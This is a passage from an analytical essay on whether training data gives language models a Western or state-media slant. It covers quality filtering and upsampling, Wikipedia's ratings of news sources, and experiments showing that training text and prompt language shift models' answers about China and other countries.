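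Style and viewpoint also can't be fully separated. The GPT-3 classifier scores a page by its words, so if "annexed" is more common in the BBC and Wikipedia than in the average web page, it may raise the score a little, while "rejoined" may not. One verb will rarely decide whether an article of several hundred words passes the filter, but a whole vocabulary might, particularly at α = 9, where small differences in score have large effects. Gururangan and colleagues have released their copy of the classifier, so anyone could test this by scoring two versions of an article about Crimea, one using the Ukrainian government's vocabulary and the other using the Russian government's. Nearly equal scores would mean that the filter is responding to style rather than viewpoint.

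Some evidence from domestic politics suggests that filtering has little effect on the balance of viewpoints. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from several training collections as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Olmo 3's developers used a broad collection for most of pretraining and a more strictly filtered one near the end. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the broad collection and by 1.66 to 1 in the filtered one. The share of documents with any political leaning was 6.0 percent in the broad collection and 4.9 percent in the filtered one.

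The second collection may differ from the first in its sources as well as its filtering, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. The balance between left and right is also a poor proxy for the balance between American and Chinese perspectives. A filter could preserve the first and still change the second, because American writers on the left and the right both write in the style of American newspapers. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a filter that selects strongly for quality must also select strongly for political views.

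### Upsampling: reading some sources several times

After filtering, developers decide how often each source appears in training. Repeating a favoured source is called upsampling. GPT-3's developers did this openly, mixing five collections in proportions that deliberately did not match their sizes. In the table below, the second column gives each collection's size in tokens (words and word fragments), and the third gives the share it would have had in a proportional mix.

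| Collection | Tokens | Proportional share | Actual share | Times read in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (Reddit links) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia between three and four times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* accepts a small amount of overfitting, where the model learns some passages too literally, in exchange for better text.

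Upsampling multiplies the effect of filtering. A news article that Reddit users had linked to appeared in GPT-3's training an average of 2.9 times. An article found only in Common Crawl with a score of 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of passing the filter and then a 44 percent chance of being used in training, so it appeared about 0.19 times on average. With a score of 0.5, the average was about 0.01. The Reddit link therefore increased an article's expected appearances by a factor of about 15 in the first case and 250 in the second. If WebText2 had roughly the same sources as OpenWebText, the ten American, British and Canadian publishers at the top of the list would have supplied about 2 percent of GPT-3's training text, not far below Wikipedia's share.

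A specific and fairly strong mechanism supports the Western-sources view of GPT-3. Its developers favoured a collection full of Anglo-American news and used a filter to find more text of the same kind. It is harder to say how much of this applies to current models. Gaperon's developers used quality scores to decide how often to sample a page as well as whether to keep it, and Olmo 3's final stage of pretraining also gives extra weight to selected text. Upsampling is still used, but the favoured text is now often educational or instructional, and its national origin is less obvious than that of a list headed by the BBC.

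The repeated pages in English FineWeb amount to unplanned upsampling, which favours outlets with free and lasting archives whatever their quality scores.

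## Wikipedia's ratings of news sources

Developers train models on Wikipedia and use it as a standard for judging other text, so its choice of sources can influence a model even if the model isn't trained on those sources directly. On English Wikipedia, volunteer editors record many of these choices in the perennial sources list, a public table that rates outlets whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. They rate the *New York Times* as generally reliable and generally prohibit citing RT, which is consistent with a Western bias, but several of their other ratings don't fit that pattern.

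### How editors rate a source

A rating usually begins on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum where any editor can ask whether a source is good enough to cite. If the question keeps coming back, someone can open a request for comment, a formal discussion in which editors choose between set options and give evidence. In May 2022, for example, a request on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard asked which description best fitted the Russian state news agency TASS:

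1. generally reliable for factual reporting
2. reliability unclear, or additional considerations apply
3. generally unreliable for factual reporting
4. publishes false or fabricated information, and should be deprecated

Another editor then closes the discussion by stating what the participants agreed on, based on the strength of their arguments as well as the number of people on each side. That statement normally stands until a newer request for comment overturns it. Editors summarise the outcome in an entry on Wikipedia's perennial sources list, which is officially an information page and not a policy. An outlet may be missing from the list simply because nobody has argued about it.

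The list has five categories:

- **Generally reliable:** the outlet has a reputation for checking facts and getting them right.
- **No consensus:** editors disagree, or the answer depends on the topic. News reports often call this "marginally reliable".
- **Generally unreliable:** editors should not normally use the source, and should never use it for information about a living person.
- **Deprecated:** editors generally prohibit the source as a reference, with narrow exceptions.
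- **Blacklisted:** the software refuses to save an edit that links to the site, usually because someone has spammed Wikipedia with links to it.

Deprecation began in 2017, when editors decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had a "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Later proposals mostly borrow the wording of that decision. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, a bot typically reverts links to deprecated sources if they were added by unregistered users or users whose accounts are less than seven days old. More established editors typically see a warning they can dismiss.

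Deprecation is narrower than a ban, although newspapers often describe it as one. An editor can still cite RT for its own viewpoint or for uncontroversial facts about the company. Editors are also supposed to review old citations one at a time instead of deleting them all. However, they may assume that a claim is wrong if they can find it only in a deprecated source. This could affect which facts an article includes as well as its wording, because an event that only Russian state media reported will rarely get in.

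The categories also do not rank all the world's media. Editors deprecate a source mainly to avoid repeating the same argument about it. The same page says that deprecated sources are not uniquely unreliable, and that editors cannot defend a source by pointing to a worse one that has not been deprecated.

### State outlets

People sometimes assume that Wikipedia treats all Russian and Chinese state media alike. Editors have in fact given them three different ratings:

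| Outlet | Owner or funder | Rating | Decision | Main reason or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | Russian state | Deprecated | 2020 | Publishes false or fabricated information |
| Sputnik | Russian state | Deprecated | 2020 | Same, with bias and disinformation |
| CGTN | Chinese state | Deprecated | 2020 | False or fabricated information; some editors also object to its airing of forced confessions |
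| Global Times | Chinese Communist Party | Deprecated | 2020 | False information, propaganda and conspiracy theories |
| Press TV | Iranian state | Deprecated | 2020 | Disinformation, conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial |
| TASS | Russian state | Generally unreliable | 2022 | Biased where the Russian government has an interest |
| Xinhua | Chinese state | No consensus | 2020 | Reliable except where Beijing has a reason to use it for propaganda |
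| Al Jazeera | Qatari state | Generally reliable | 2024 | Biased on the Arab–Israeli conflict and on Qatar's interests |

Xinhua is the outlet whose rating people most often get wrong. In the June 2025 text of Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors agree that it is generally reliable for factual reporting, except on subjects in which the Chinese government has a stake. On those subjects, almost all editors distrust it, and some would deprecate it. They could not agree on a single label for the whole agency, so the list puts it in the middle category, along with *China Daily*. Neither was among the deprecated sources in March 2026.

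Editors also reached a rough consensus against deprecating TASS, although the request for comment opened less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, they had put TASS in the middle category in 2019 and moved it down to "generally unreliable" in 2022. They still consider it reliable for quotations from the Kremlin.

The ratings seem intended to separate outlets that invent stories from those that report ordinary events accurately but slant political ones. A policy of excluding the West's rivals would hardly have spared Xinhua and TASS, the two state agencies with the widest everyday use. However, editors deprecated all five outlets at the top of the table in a single year, and by March 2026 they had not discussed any of them except CGTN for at least four calendar years. Those ratings therefore reflect arguments from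 around 2020, not continuous monitoring.

The ratings also depend on how an editor words the question. In January 2021 one editor argued on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that the ruling against CGTN, China's international broadcaster, also covered its parent network, CCTV. Others replied that a ruling covers a source and its subsidiaries but not its parent or sister outlets. By the same rule, deprecating the *News of the World* did not affect *The Times*, which had the same owner. CGTN ran six of CCTV's more than fifty channels, so most of the network had no rating.

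Wikipedia's editors disagreed about whether CCTV should have a rating. One thought CGTN was the most reliable part of CCTV, so the rest deserved deprecation even more. Another answered that broadcasts for domestic and foreign audiences involve different conflicts of interest and need separate discussions. A third thought a rating was pointless because no one would cite Chinese state media for anything controversial.

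### How a rival government's account still gets in

The dispute over CCTV started with claims that the Chinese authorities had found firearms in a Tibetan temple. The *Sydney Morning Herald* and Reuters had reported the claims and mentioned CCTV. The other editors saw no problem with using the newspaper, as long as the article presented the find as a claim by Chinese state media. A government's account can therefore enter Wikipedia through a Western newspaper even when editors would not accept the government's own broadcaster as a source.

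State-written text can also enter Wikipedia through another copy, because the rating applies to the publisher. The *Global Times* website, for example, carries announcements that government agencies wrote, and editors who want to use one should look for the same text elsewhere. Web-address counts have a similar limit, and they missed most of the state-coordinated text in Chinese training data.

The ratings allow Wikipedia articles to include Moscow's or Beijing's position, and mainly affect how they present it. A fact from Reuters can appear as a plain statement, but the same kind of statement from Xinhua on a sensitive subject needs a phrase such as "according to Chinese state media". This is usually sensible, since readers should know when a claim comes from an interested party. It could also teach a model to treat what Western agencies report as fact and what other governments say as claims.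 That is close to the definition of pro-Western framing, even if every decision about attribution is right. Researchers could count how often this difference in attribution appears in articles about subjects such as NATO and Russia.

The June 2025 text of Wikipedia's perennial sources list rates the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse and Reuters as generally reliable, including when other outlets republish their reports. These are three of the four Western agencies that critics of the "one-way flow" of news complained about in the 1970s. Citations to a Kenyan or Indonesian newspaper that fills its foreign pages with their reports will therefore make the sources look more diverse in a count by country, even though the text comes from the same agencies.

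### Western outlets under the same rules

Western outlets make up a large part of the list of deprecated sources. The March 2026 version has 63 entries, including some genealogy and music sites. More than twenty are American news or political sites, such as Breitbart, Newsmax and Occupy Democrats, and five are British newspapers, among them *The Sun*. Eight are outlets that editors associate with Russian or pro-Kremlin propaganda, three are Iranian, and three are news outlets from mainland China or Hong Kong.

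These numbers rule out a policy of protecting Western media as such, but they don't show that editors are hardest on the West. English Wikipedia's editors mostly read and argue about English-language outlets, so American and British outlets would dominate the list under almost any standard.

American government broadcasters are the best comparison because they are also state-backed. Editors rate Voice of America as generally reliable, although some worry about its neutrality and its independence from the US government. Radio Free Asia has the same rating on Wikipedia's perennial sources list, after editors in a 2021 discussion found little reason to suspect systematic inaccuracy. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty is in the middle category. Editors advise great caution with its reports from the 1950s to the early 1970s, when it had a documented relationship with the CIA, and note that it may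 omit inconvenient facts on some subjects.

The fourth, the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, is deprecated. It runs Radio y Televisión Martí, which broadcasts to Cuba. In March 2024 an editor asked on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard for a ruling on the office's parent, the US Agency for Global Media, as a whole. Another editor defended Voice of America's record of accuracy, and the proposer soon suggested closing the request. Half of the participants had wanted to consider each broadcaster separately, so the proposer opened a new request on the noticeboard about the Cuba office alone. Editors concluded that the office presented opinion as fact and promoted propaganda, including antisemitic conspiracy theories.

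This is good evidence that editors will reject an American state outlet if they believe its record is bad enough, but it doesn't show that they hold all state outlets to the same standard. Editors give Voice of America the top rating despite reservations about its dependence on a government, while they deny Xinhua that rating because of the same concern. Differences in the two outlets' independence may well justify this. But the State Media Monitor moved Voice of America's parent agency from "independent" to "controlled" in 2025, and that June the Wikipedia rating still relied on a 2021 request for comment. A new discussion would test whether editors change their minds about an American broadcaster when its independence is in doubt.

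The major American newspapers are easier to rate. Wikipedia editors rate the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, like the *New York Times*, as generally reliable for news, though they apply separate rules to opinion columns and blogs. The BBC's reliability is so uncontroversial that one editor, in a 2024 Wikipedia discussion about shortening the list, cited it as an outlet that needs no entry.

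Among lower-rated sources, ratings vary by topic and period. Editors rate Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science, and the *Washington Free Beacon* as unreliable up to 2018 but reliable from 2019, when it had a new editor. A prejudice for or against a whole country's media would not produce different ratings for two periods of one American website.

### Press freedom as a reason

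In some entries, editors do count an outlet's country against it. They consider Al Arabiya and *Arab News*, both linked to the Saudi government, not independent on Saudi politics, partly because they publish in a country with low press freedom. They consider both outlets usable on other topics. Editors rate Singapore's *Straits Times* generally reliable but warn about self-censorship and political interference.

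This applies the accuracy view as a rule of thumb. An outlet can be rated less reliable because of where it operates, before anyone has found an error in it. Testing whether the rule matches outlets' accuracy would require comparing their actual errors.

Editors make exceptions to the rule. Al Jazeera has the top rating, although Qatar is not a democracy and the State Media Monitor classes its state media as controlled. The *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong, *The Wire* in India and Rappler in the Philippines also have the top rating, though editors advise extra scrutiny of the *Post*'s coverage of the Chinese Communist Party and of Alibaba, which owns the paper. Outlets outside the West can therefore get a good rating, but they seem to need some visible distance from their governments.

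Editors' treatment of Western outlets that oppose American foreign policy is the other possible source of a Western lean. Editors deprecated MintPress News in 2019 and The Grayzone in 2020 for publishing false or fabricated information. In contrast, the entry for Antiwar.com, which dates from 2011, lists the site as generally unreliable and gives only its bias or strong opinions as a reason. Editors usually insist that bias and unreliability are different. If they let bias count against critics of American wars more often than against supporters, the list would lean pro-Western in a way that the treatment of RT does not reveal. One short entry cannot establish this, and editors have also rated the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an American anti-communist group, unreliable for misinformation.

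### Critics and their replies

Most public criticism of the ratings has little to do with geopolitics. The Media Research Center, a conservative American group, calls the list a blacklist biased against conservative outlets. In 2017 an editorial in *The Times* of London suggested that editors disliked the *Daily Mail*'s opinions more than they cared about its errors. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, replied that the paper ran stories "that simply aren't true".

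Defenders can also point to Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site that editors deprecated in 2018, a year before One America News and *The Epoch Times*, though one example doesn't prove balance. To show bias, critics would have to find conservative outlets rated worse than left-wing outlets with similar error rates. Counting the poorly rated conservative outlets isn't enough, because conservative sites may publish more falsehoods, or may just attract more attention from editors.

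The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson gives some support to both sides. He argues that classifying sources helped make Wikipedia firmly opposed to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, but also gave it an apparent liberal bent in American politics. By his account, editors more sympathetic to fringe theories or to conservatism became unhappy, and some left. If so, later discussions were among editors who already agreed more, and their consensus is weaker evidence than the same consensus from a more mixed group.

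Critics also object that it is unclear who the volunteer editors are and who vets them, and the writer Ashley Rindsberg has described the list as the creation of a single influential editor. Defenders usually reply that the discussions are public and archived, so anyone can check how editors reached a rating. But readers still cannot tell whether some of the editors work for a government or a campaign group.

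In 2024 about 120 Wikipedia editors spent two months discussing the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They concluded that it was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where they considered it a pro-Israel advocacy group, but reliable on American hate groups. More than forty Jewish organisations protested. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said that it does not intervene in such decisions. The decision counts against the view that Wikipedia's ratings are simply pro-Western, since editors downgraded a prominent American organisation on a subject where it sides with an American ally.

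### What a rating does to citations

*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova et al., 2023) found that the median lifespan of a citation on English Wikipedia fell by more than two thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. The study used the September 2021 version of the list, which covered 356 web domains, including 36 deprecated and 18 blacklisted ones.

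Citation lifespans may overstate or understate the effect of the ratings. Editors tend to propose deprecation when a source is already in dispute, so some of its citations might have disappeared without a ruling. But lifespans omit citations that editors never save because of the warning, and the ratings may have a larger effect on these. Removing a citation also may not change the article's text, since an editor can replace RT with Reuters and leave the sentence as it was.

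*What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared Wikipedia with xAI's rival encyclopedia Grokipedia, found that 12.7 percent of English Wikipedia's citations were to sources the list rates generally reliable, 2.9 percent to generally unreliable ones and 0.04 percent to blacklisted ones. The remaining 84 percent or so must be to deprecated sources, sources without a consensus, and websites and books that the list does not rate, which presumably make up most of the remainder.

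The list had grown to 880 domains by then, but it can't directly explain most of Wikipedia's choices of sources. If Wikipedia's citations lean Western, that is probably largely because its editors read English and cite what they can find and open. Counting citations by the publisher's home country would measure that lean far better than reading the ratings. The count would have to separate topics, because an article on Ohio will cite American newspapers whatever the sourcing rules.

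Grokipedia, whose sourcing is looser, cited at least one blacklisted source in about 5.5 percent of its articles, nine times Wikipedia's share (which works out to roughly 0.6 percent). *What did Elon change?* also notes that Wikipedia does not strictly enforce its own list, so some unreliable citations remain.

### Other language editions

The ratings described so far apply only to English Wikipedia. Each language edition makes its own rules, and most have no comparable ratings. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found source reliability lists in twelve editions in May 2023. Editors were actively maintaining only six of them: English, Russian, French, Persian, Swedish and Chinese. The Persian list contained 14 sources, and the French one gave no explicit reliability labels. The German, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese editions were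 not among the twelve.

Wikipedia's language editions can differ sharply in the sources they use. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, while English Wikipedia has deprecated three Iranian outlets, Press TV, HispanTV and Tasnim. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union team that tracks Russian disinformation, reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited pro-Russian disinformation sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted. The team's purpose is to counter Moscow's messages, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check the citations because Wikipedia's pages are public.

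*Wikipedia as a Reliable Information Source*, a University of Geneva comparison of the Chinese and English editions, describes research that found a higher share of unreliable references in the Chinese edition. Two of the main causes were Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the *Global Times*, and *The Epoch Times*, which strongly opposes the Chinese Communist Party. English Wikipedia has deprecated both papers. Weak rules on sources evidently let in propaganda from both sides, so they don't necessarily push the edition towards Beijing. The comparison also mentions suspected efforts to elect administrators sympathetic to the Chinese government, which would influence the edition more directly than planting citations.

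Researchers who use English Wikipedia's ratings to judge other language editions are partly measuring how much those editions disagree with English Wikipedia's editors. This matters little for a site that invents stories, but it matters more for a source such as Xinhua, which even those editors disagree about.

The differences between editions suggest that Wikipedia could expose language models to different framings in different languages. A model's Persian training text may include Iranian state media's account twice, once from the outlets' own pages and again from Wikipedia articles that rely on them. Wikipedia's ratings discourage this repetition in English. This fits the idea that the Western-sources view may be right in some languages and the state-media view in others. It is still a prediction, though, because a Persian article that cites a state agency may be citing it for a football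 score rather than for an account of a protest.

### From Wikipedia to a model's answer

The best-documented ways Wikipedia influences models are as training text and as a standard for quality filters. The ratings could also affect filters that learn from the pages Wikipedia cites. If editors stop citing RT, fewer RT pages can serve as examples of good text. This effect follows from the filters' design, but its size is unknown.

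The ratings have no direct effect on web crawls. Wikipedia editors deprecated RT and Sputnik in 2020, yet FineWeb still contains millions of English pages from Russian state media. A model that uses FineWeb may be trained on both a deprecated outlet's pages and Wikipedia articles whose editors avoid citing that outlet.

Wikipedia can also influence an assistant's answers through search, when the assistant retrieves an article and cites it. The article's current wording then matters, including any edits made since the model's training ended.

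Wikipedia articles also supply the correct answers for some of the tests developers use to judge models, including two well-known ones, Stanford's SQuAD and Google's Natural Questions. Salnikov and colleagues, who tested models on rival national accounts of history, likewise drew their events mainly from Wikipedia. A developer who improves a model's score on such tests rewards agreement with Wikipedia. This is harmless for the date of a battle but could matter more for a question such as who started the war, though the standard tests mostly ask for names, dates and places.

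Researchers also use the list's ratings as labels for reliable and unreliable references. Baigutanova and colleagues did this, and *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* did the same across languages. A developer could use the labels to train a classifier or to tell a search assistant which sites to trust. This is plausible because the list is free and public, but it is an inference from the labels' convenience. A developer who used only the labels would probably lose most of what makes the ratings defensible. A label of "no consensus" for Xinhua leaves out the editors' distinction between its ordinary reporting and its coverage of the Chinese government, and a single label for Al Jazeera leaves out the warning about Qatar.

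The link between a rating and the framing of an answer is the least certain. For RT's deprecation to change how a model describes Crimea, editors would have to remove or avoid RT citations, the articles' wording would have to change as a result, and the model would have to learn the new wording. Only the first step has good evidence. The second is doubtful for Crimea because Russia had taken the peninsula six years before editors deprecated RT, and Wikipedia's vocabulary for it had probably settled by then.

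The second step is unusually easy to study because Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles. Researchers could take articles that lost an RT or *Global Times* citation after 2020, compare the sentences before and after, and do the same for similar articles that never cited either outlet. If the wording barely changed, the ratings would matter mostly to readers who check footnotes. If it did change, researchers could train two copies of a small open model, one on the old versions and one on the new, to test whether the difference affects the model's answers.

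## Whether changing the training text changes the answers

Researchers can directly test how training text affects a model's answers by training copies of one model on different text and asking them the same questions. Counting the outlets in a training collection cannot show this effect. Tests of this kind have used Chinese encyclopedias, partisan American news and Chinese state news, and each time the models' answers reflected the political slant of the text to some extent. Nobody appears to have compared Western news with news from elsewhere in this way, so the evidence about English training text is much less direct.

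### Early experiments

Some of the first evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained one set of embeddings on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and another on Chinese Wikipedia, which the government blocks on the mainland. "Democracy" was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia version and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias also have different contributors. Embeddings also don't answer questions, so the result shows only that a model can learn political associations from its training text.

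In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, additional pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning American news and Reddit posts. They then had the models respond to the statements in a political questionnaire. The models mostly moved towards the politics of the added text, though often not far. No other study has come closer to varying the Western news in a model's training text. But both sides of the comparison were largely American, so it provides little evidence about whether American newspapers as a group give a model an American view of Russia or China.

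### Adding Chinese news to Llama 2

Waight and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment as the third of their six studies. They used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text, and so probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. The experiment had five steps:

1. They assembled three collections of Chinese text: newspaper articles that the government had scripted, unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, and ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length, and removed web pages that shared much wording with state-coordinated media.
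2. They gave a separate copy of Llama 2 additional pretraining on each collection and saved a version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000.
3. They trained every saved version, and the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions and sample answers, mostly in English, so that all of them could answer questions.
4. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether its courts are trustworthy and how to evaluate Mao Zedong.
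5. They had GPT-4o compare each answer with the original model's answer to the same question and pick the one more favourable to China.

After the model was retrained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o picked its answer as more favorable to China almost 80 percent of the time, or on about 115 of the 144 questions. A rate of 50 percent would mean no consistent difference. The comparison shows which answer was more favorable, but not how far the answers moved or whether they were pro-government. A model that had called China's parliament powerless would be counted as more favorable whether it now called the parliament weak or praised it as highly democratic. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own. The share that reflected well on China still rose, most of all after training on scripted news.

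The added text was tiny compared with the roughly two trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 2. It consisted of 6,400 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million tokens in total.

Two of the questions show what the changes looked like after 64,000 examples:

| Version of Llama 2 | Is China an autocracy? | Are China's local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | To a certain extent |
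| With ordinary Chinese web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| With unscripted state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but with problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
| With scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The version trained on scripted state news gives Beijing's own account of its political system. The pattern is less clear in the other rows. On elections, the version trained on ordinary web pages is more flattering than the one trained on unscripted state news. It describes a "multi-party system", which is wrong in the ordinary sense of the term because no other party can compete with the Communist Party for power. A favourable answer may therefore come from a model's mistakes as well as from propaganda.

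All three collections, including the ordinary web pages, moved the answers in the same direction, so the 80 percent does not measure the effect of state scripting alone. A better measure is how much further the scripted news moved the answers than the other two collections did. This comparison is informative because the unscripted articles came from the same controlled press and covered broadly similar subjects.

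The web pages may have moved the answers because ordinary Chinese writing about China is friendlier to its government than the mostly English text Llama 2 was first trained on. Some official phrasing probably also survived the filter, which looked for copied passages and would miss a paraphrase. Alternatively, training on more Chinese text may have changed how the model answers in Chinese, whatever the text was about. Training on a fourth collection of only football reports and recipes would help separate these explanations.

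The effect was strongest on questions in Chinese. It also appeared in other languages, especially those that share written characters with simplified Chinese: traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Answers in English shifted in the same direction, but less. Training on scripted news evidently made answers about China more favorable to Beijing, while answers about the other five countries in the test, including the United States, changed much less.

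### How far the experiment reaches

Every version went through the same post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions before it answered, and the shift remained. This is evidence against the strong form of the developer view, but it is not decisive, because the instruction set was small and nobody designed it to correct the model's politics. When Waight and colleagues translated the instructions into Chinese, the added news had a smaller effect. A commercial developer with far more post-training data in many languages could perhaps reduce the effect further.

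The experiment also gave the added text several advantages. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. Its earlier training data contained little Chinese text to offset the news, whereas in an ordinary training run the same articles would be scattered among millions of other Chinese pages. The researchers therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of the effect in a commercial model. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

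Differences between the questions may explain why this result seems to conflict with Bladon and Bent's finding that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China after pretraining on mainly Chinese text. Waight and colleagues asked open questions about Chinese leaders and institutions, for which state media supply ready-made phrases. Bladon and Bent asked for verdicts on invented incidents, for which no such phrases exist. A model could learn to call China a "people's democracy" without learning to favor either side in a dispute over a downed aircraft.

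### What commercial models have memorised

Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs that the same process had taken place in commercial models. One sign was that GPT and Claude models could complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely a completion must match the original. The researchers counted an ending as a match if changing fewer than 40 percent of its characters would produce the original ending. With a limit of 20 percent, the match rate fell by about half.

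A model might also complete a phrase correctly because only one ending makes sense. The researchers tested this by looking up each phrase's opening in a sample of Chinese web pages. Only 6 percent of the openings of state-coordinated phrases always led to the same ending, compared with 44 percent of those from the general web. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorisation the better explanation.

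In the same lookup, the typical general web opening appeared 3,469 times in the sample and the typical state-coordinated one only 89 times, yet the models completed the state phrases at least as often. Repetition normally makes memorisation more likely, so one would expect them to complete the general web phrases more often. Perhaps the companies removed more of the general web boilerplate as duplicates, or perhaps their Chinese training text contains proportionally more official writing than CulturaX does. Either way, a model can recite Xi Jinping's slogans and still criticise him, so memorising a slogan does not mean adopting its point of view.

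### The same question in Chinese and in English

If Chinese state media influence commercial models, the influence should show more in answers to questions asked in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put 261 political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. On the 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On the questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

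Language models then judged answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. In each family, the larger model had the wider gap. Several of the models also gave friendlier answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which fits the tone of Chinese state media towards both governments.

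Every model was also more favourable in Chinese when answering real users' questions. The researchers took 822 messages about Xi or the Communist Party from a public record of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a wider sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for writing, such as school essays or work documents, and 30 percent were for information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore reach people in text they hand in or pass on, rather than in answers they think about.

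The choice of model, though, evidently matters at least as much as the choice of language. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99 percent of the questions, in both English and Chinese. The comparison cannot separate the effect of DeepSeek's training text from that of its post-training.

Before any post-training, all seven models that Bladon and Bent tested were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The average shift was 0.32 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, all seven would have moved in the same direction only about one time in 64. After post-training, five of the seven shifted towards China in Chinese and two shifted away, and on average the gap was not reliably wider than before. This suggests that the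 language effect comes from pretraining text more than the paper's title implies.

That reading is weaker because Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua and into French in the style of Agence France-Presse. A pretrained model continues text in the style it began in, so part of the shift may come from Xinhua's style rather than the Chinese language. Mistral's measurements are uncertain here too, and GLM may already have been trained on some instruction data.

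Most of these comparisons concern opinions, which have no correct answer. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) instead asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and in Turkish and Kurdish about the Turkish–Kurdish one. The estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. When two estimates differ, at least one must be wrong, and a record of casualties can in principle show which. Slanted reporting is one possible explanation for the gap. Another is that a model that has learned little about an airstrike may give the toll of a better-known attack, and which attacks are well known differs between languages.

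### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last of their six studies, Waight and colleagues tested whether the Chinese pattern holds in other countries. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their main language, so that the country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones.

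This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Several of them, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with little text online, and models may give blander answers in languages they handle poorly. The researchers ruled out the simplest version of this objection by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The trend did not appear, so the models' answers in those languages were not just more favorable to every government. But people in countries with a controlled press may also censor themselves or sincerely support their leaders, and the study cannot separate their writing from the state's. The pattern also failed to appear in one case, when Claude Sonnet was tested with Chinese instead of English as the comparison language.

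Chupilkin found a comparable correlation for a single dispute, the war in Ukraine. He used his language averages to give each country a score. Where models leaned less towards Ukraine in a country's languages, that country tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (r = 0.57 across 35 countries), support Ukraine less in United Nations votes (r = 0.38 across 183) and give Ukraine less aid (r = 0.71 across 41, with the sign reversed).

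The training text could explain this, since people who like Russia presumably write more kindly about it. Randomness in the models' ratings could also explain part of the pattern. All of the scores were on Ukraine's side of zero, so more random ratings would pull a score towards zero and make the language look relatively pro-Russian. Models are probably most erratic in languages such as Sango, which had the score closest to zero. But randomness cannot explain the whole pattern, because models write fluent Mandarin, and its score was also closer to zero than the Swedish one (−43 against −54).

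### Newer models

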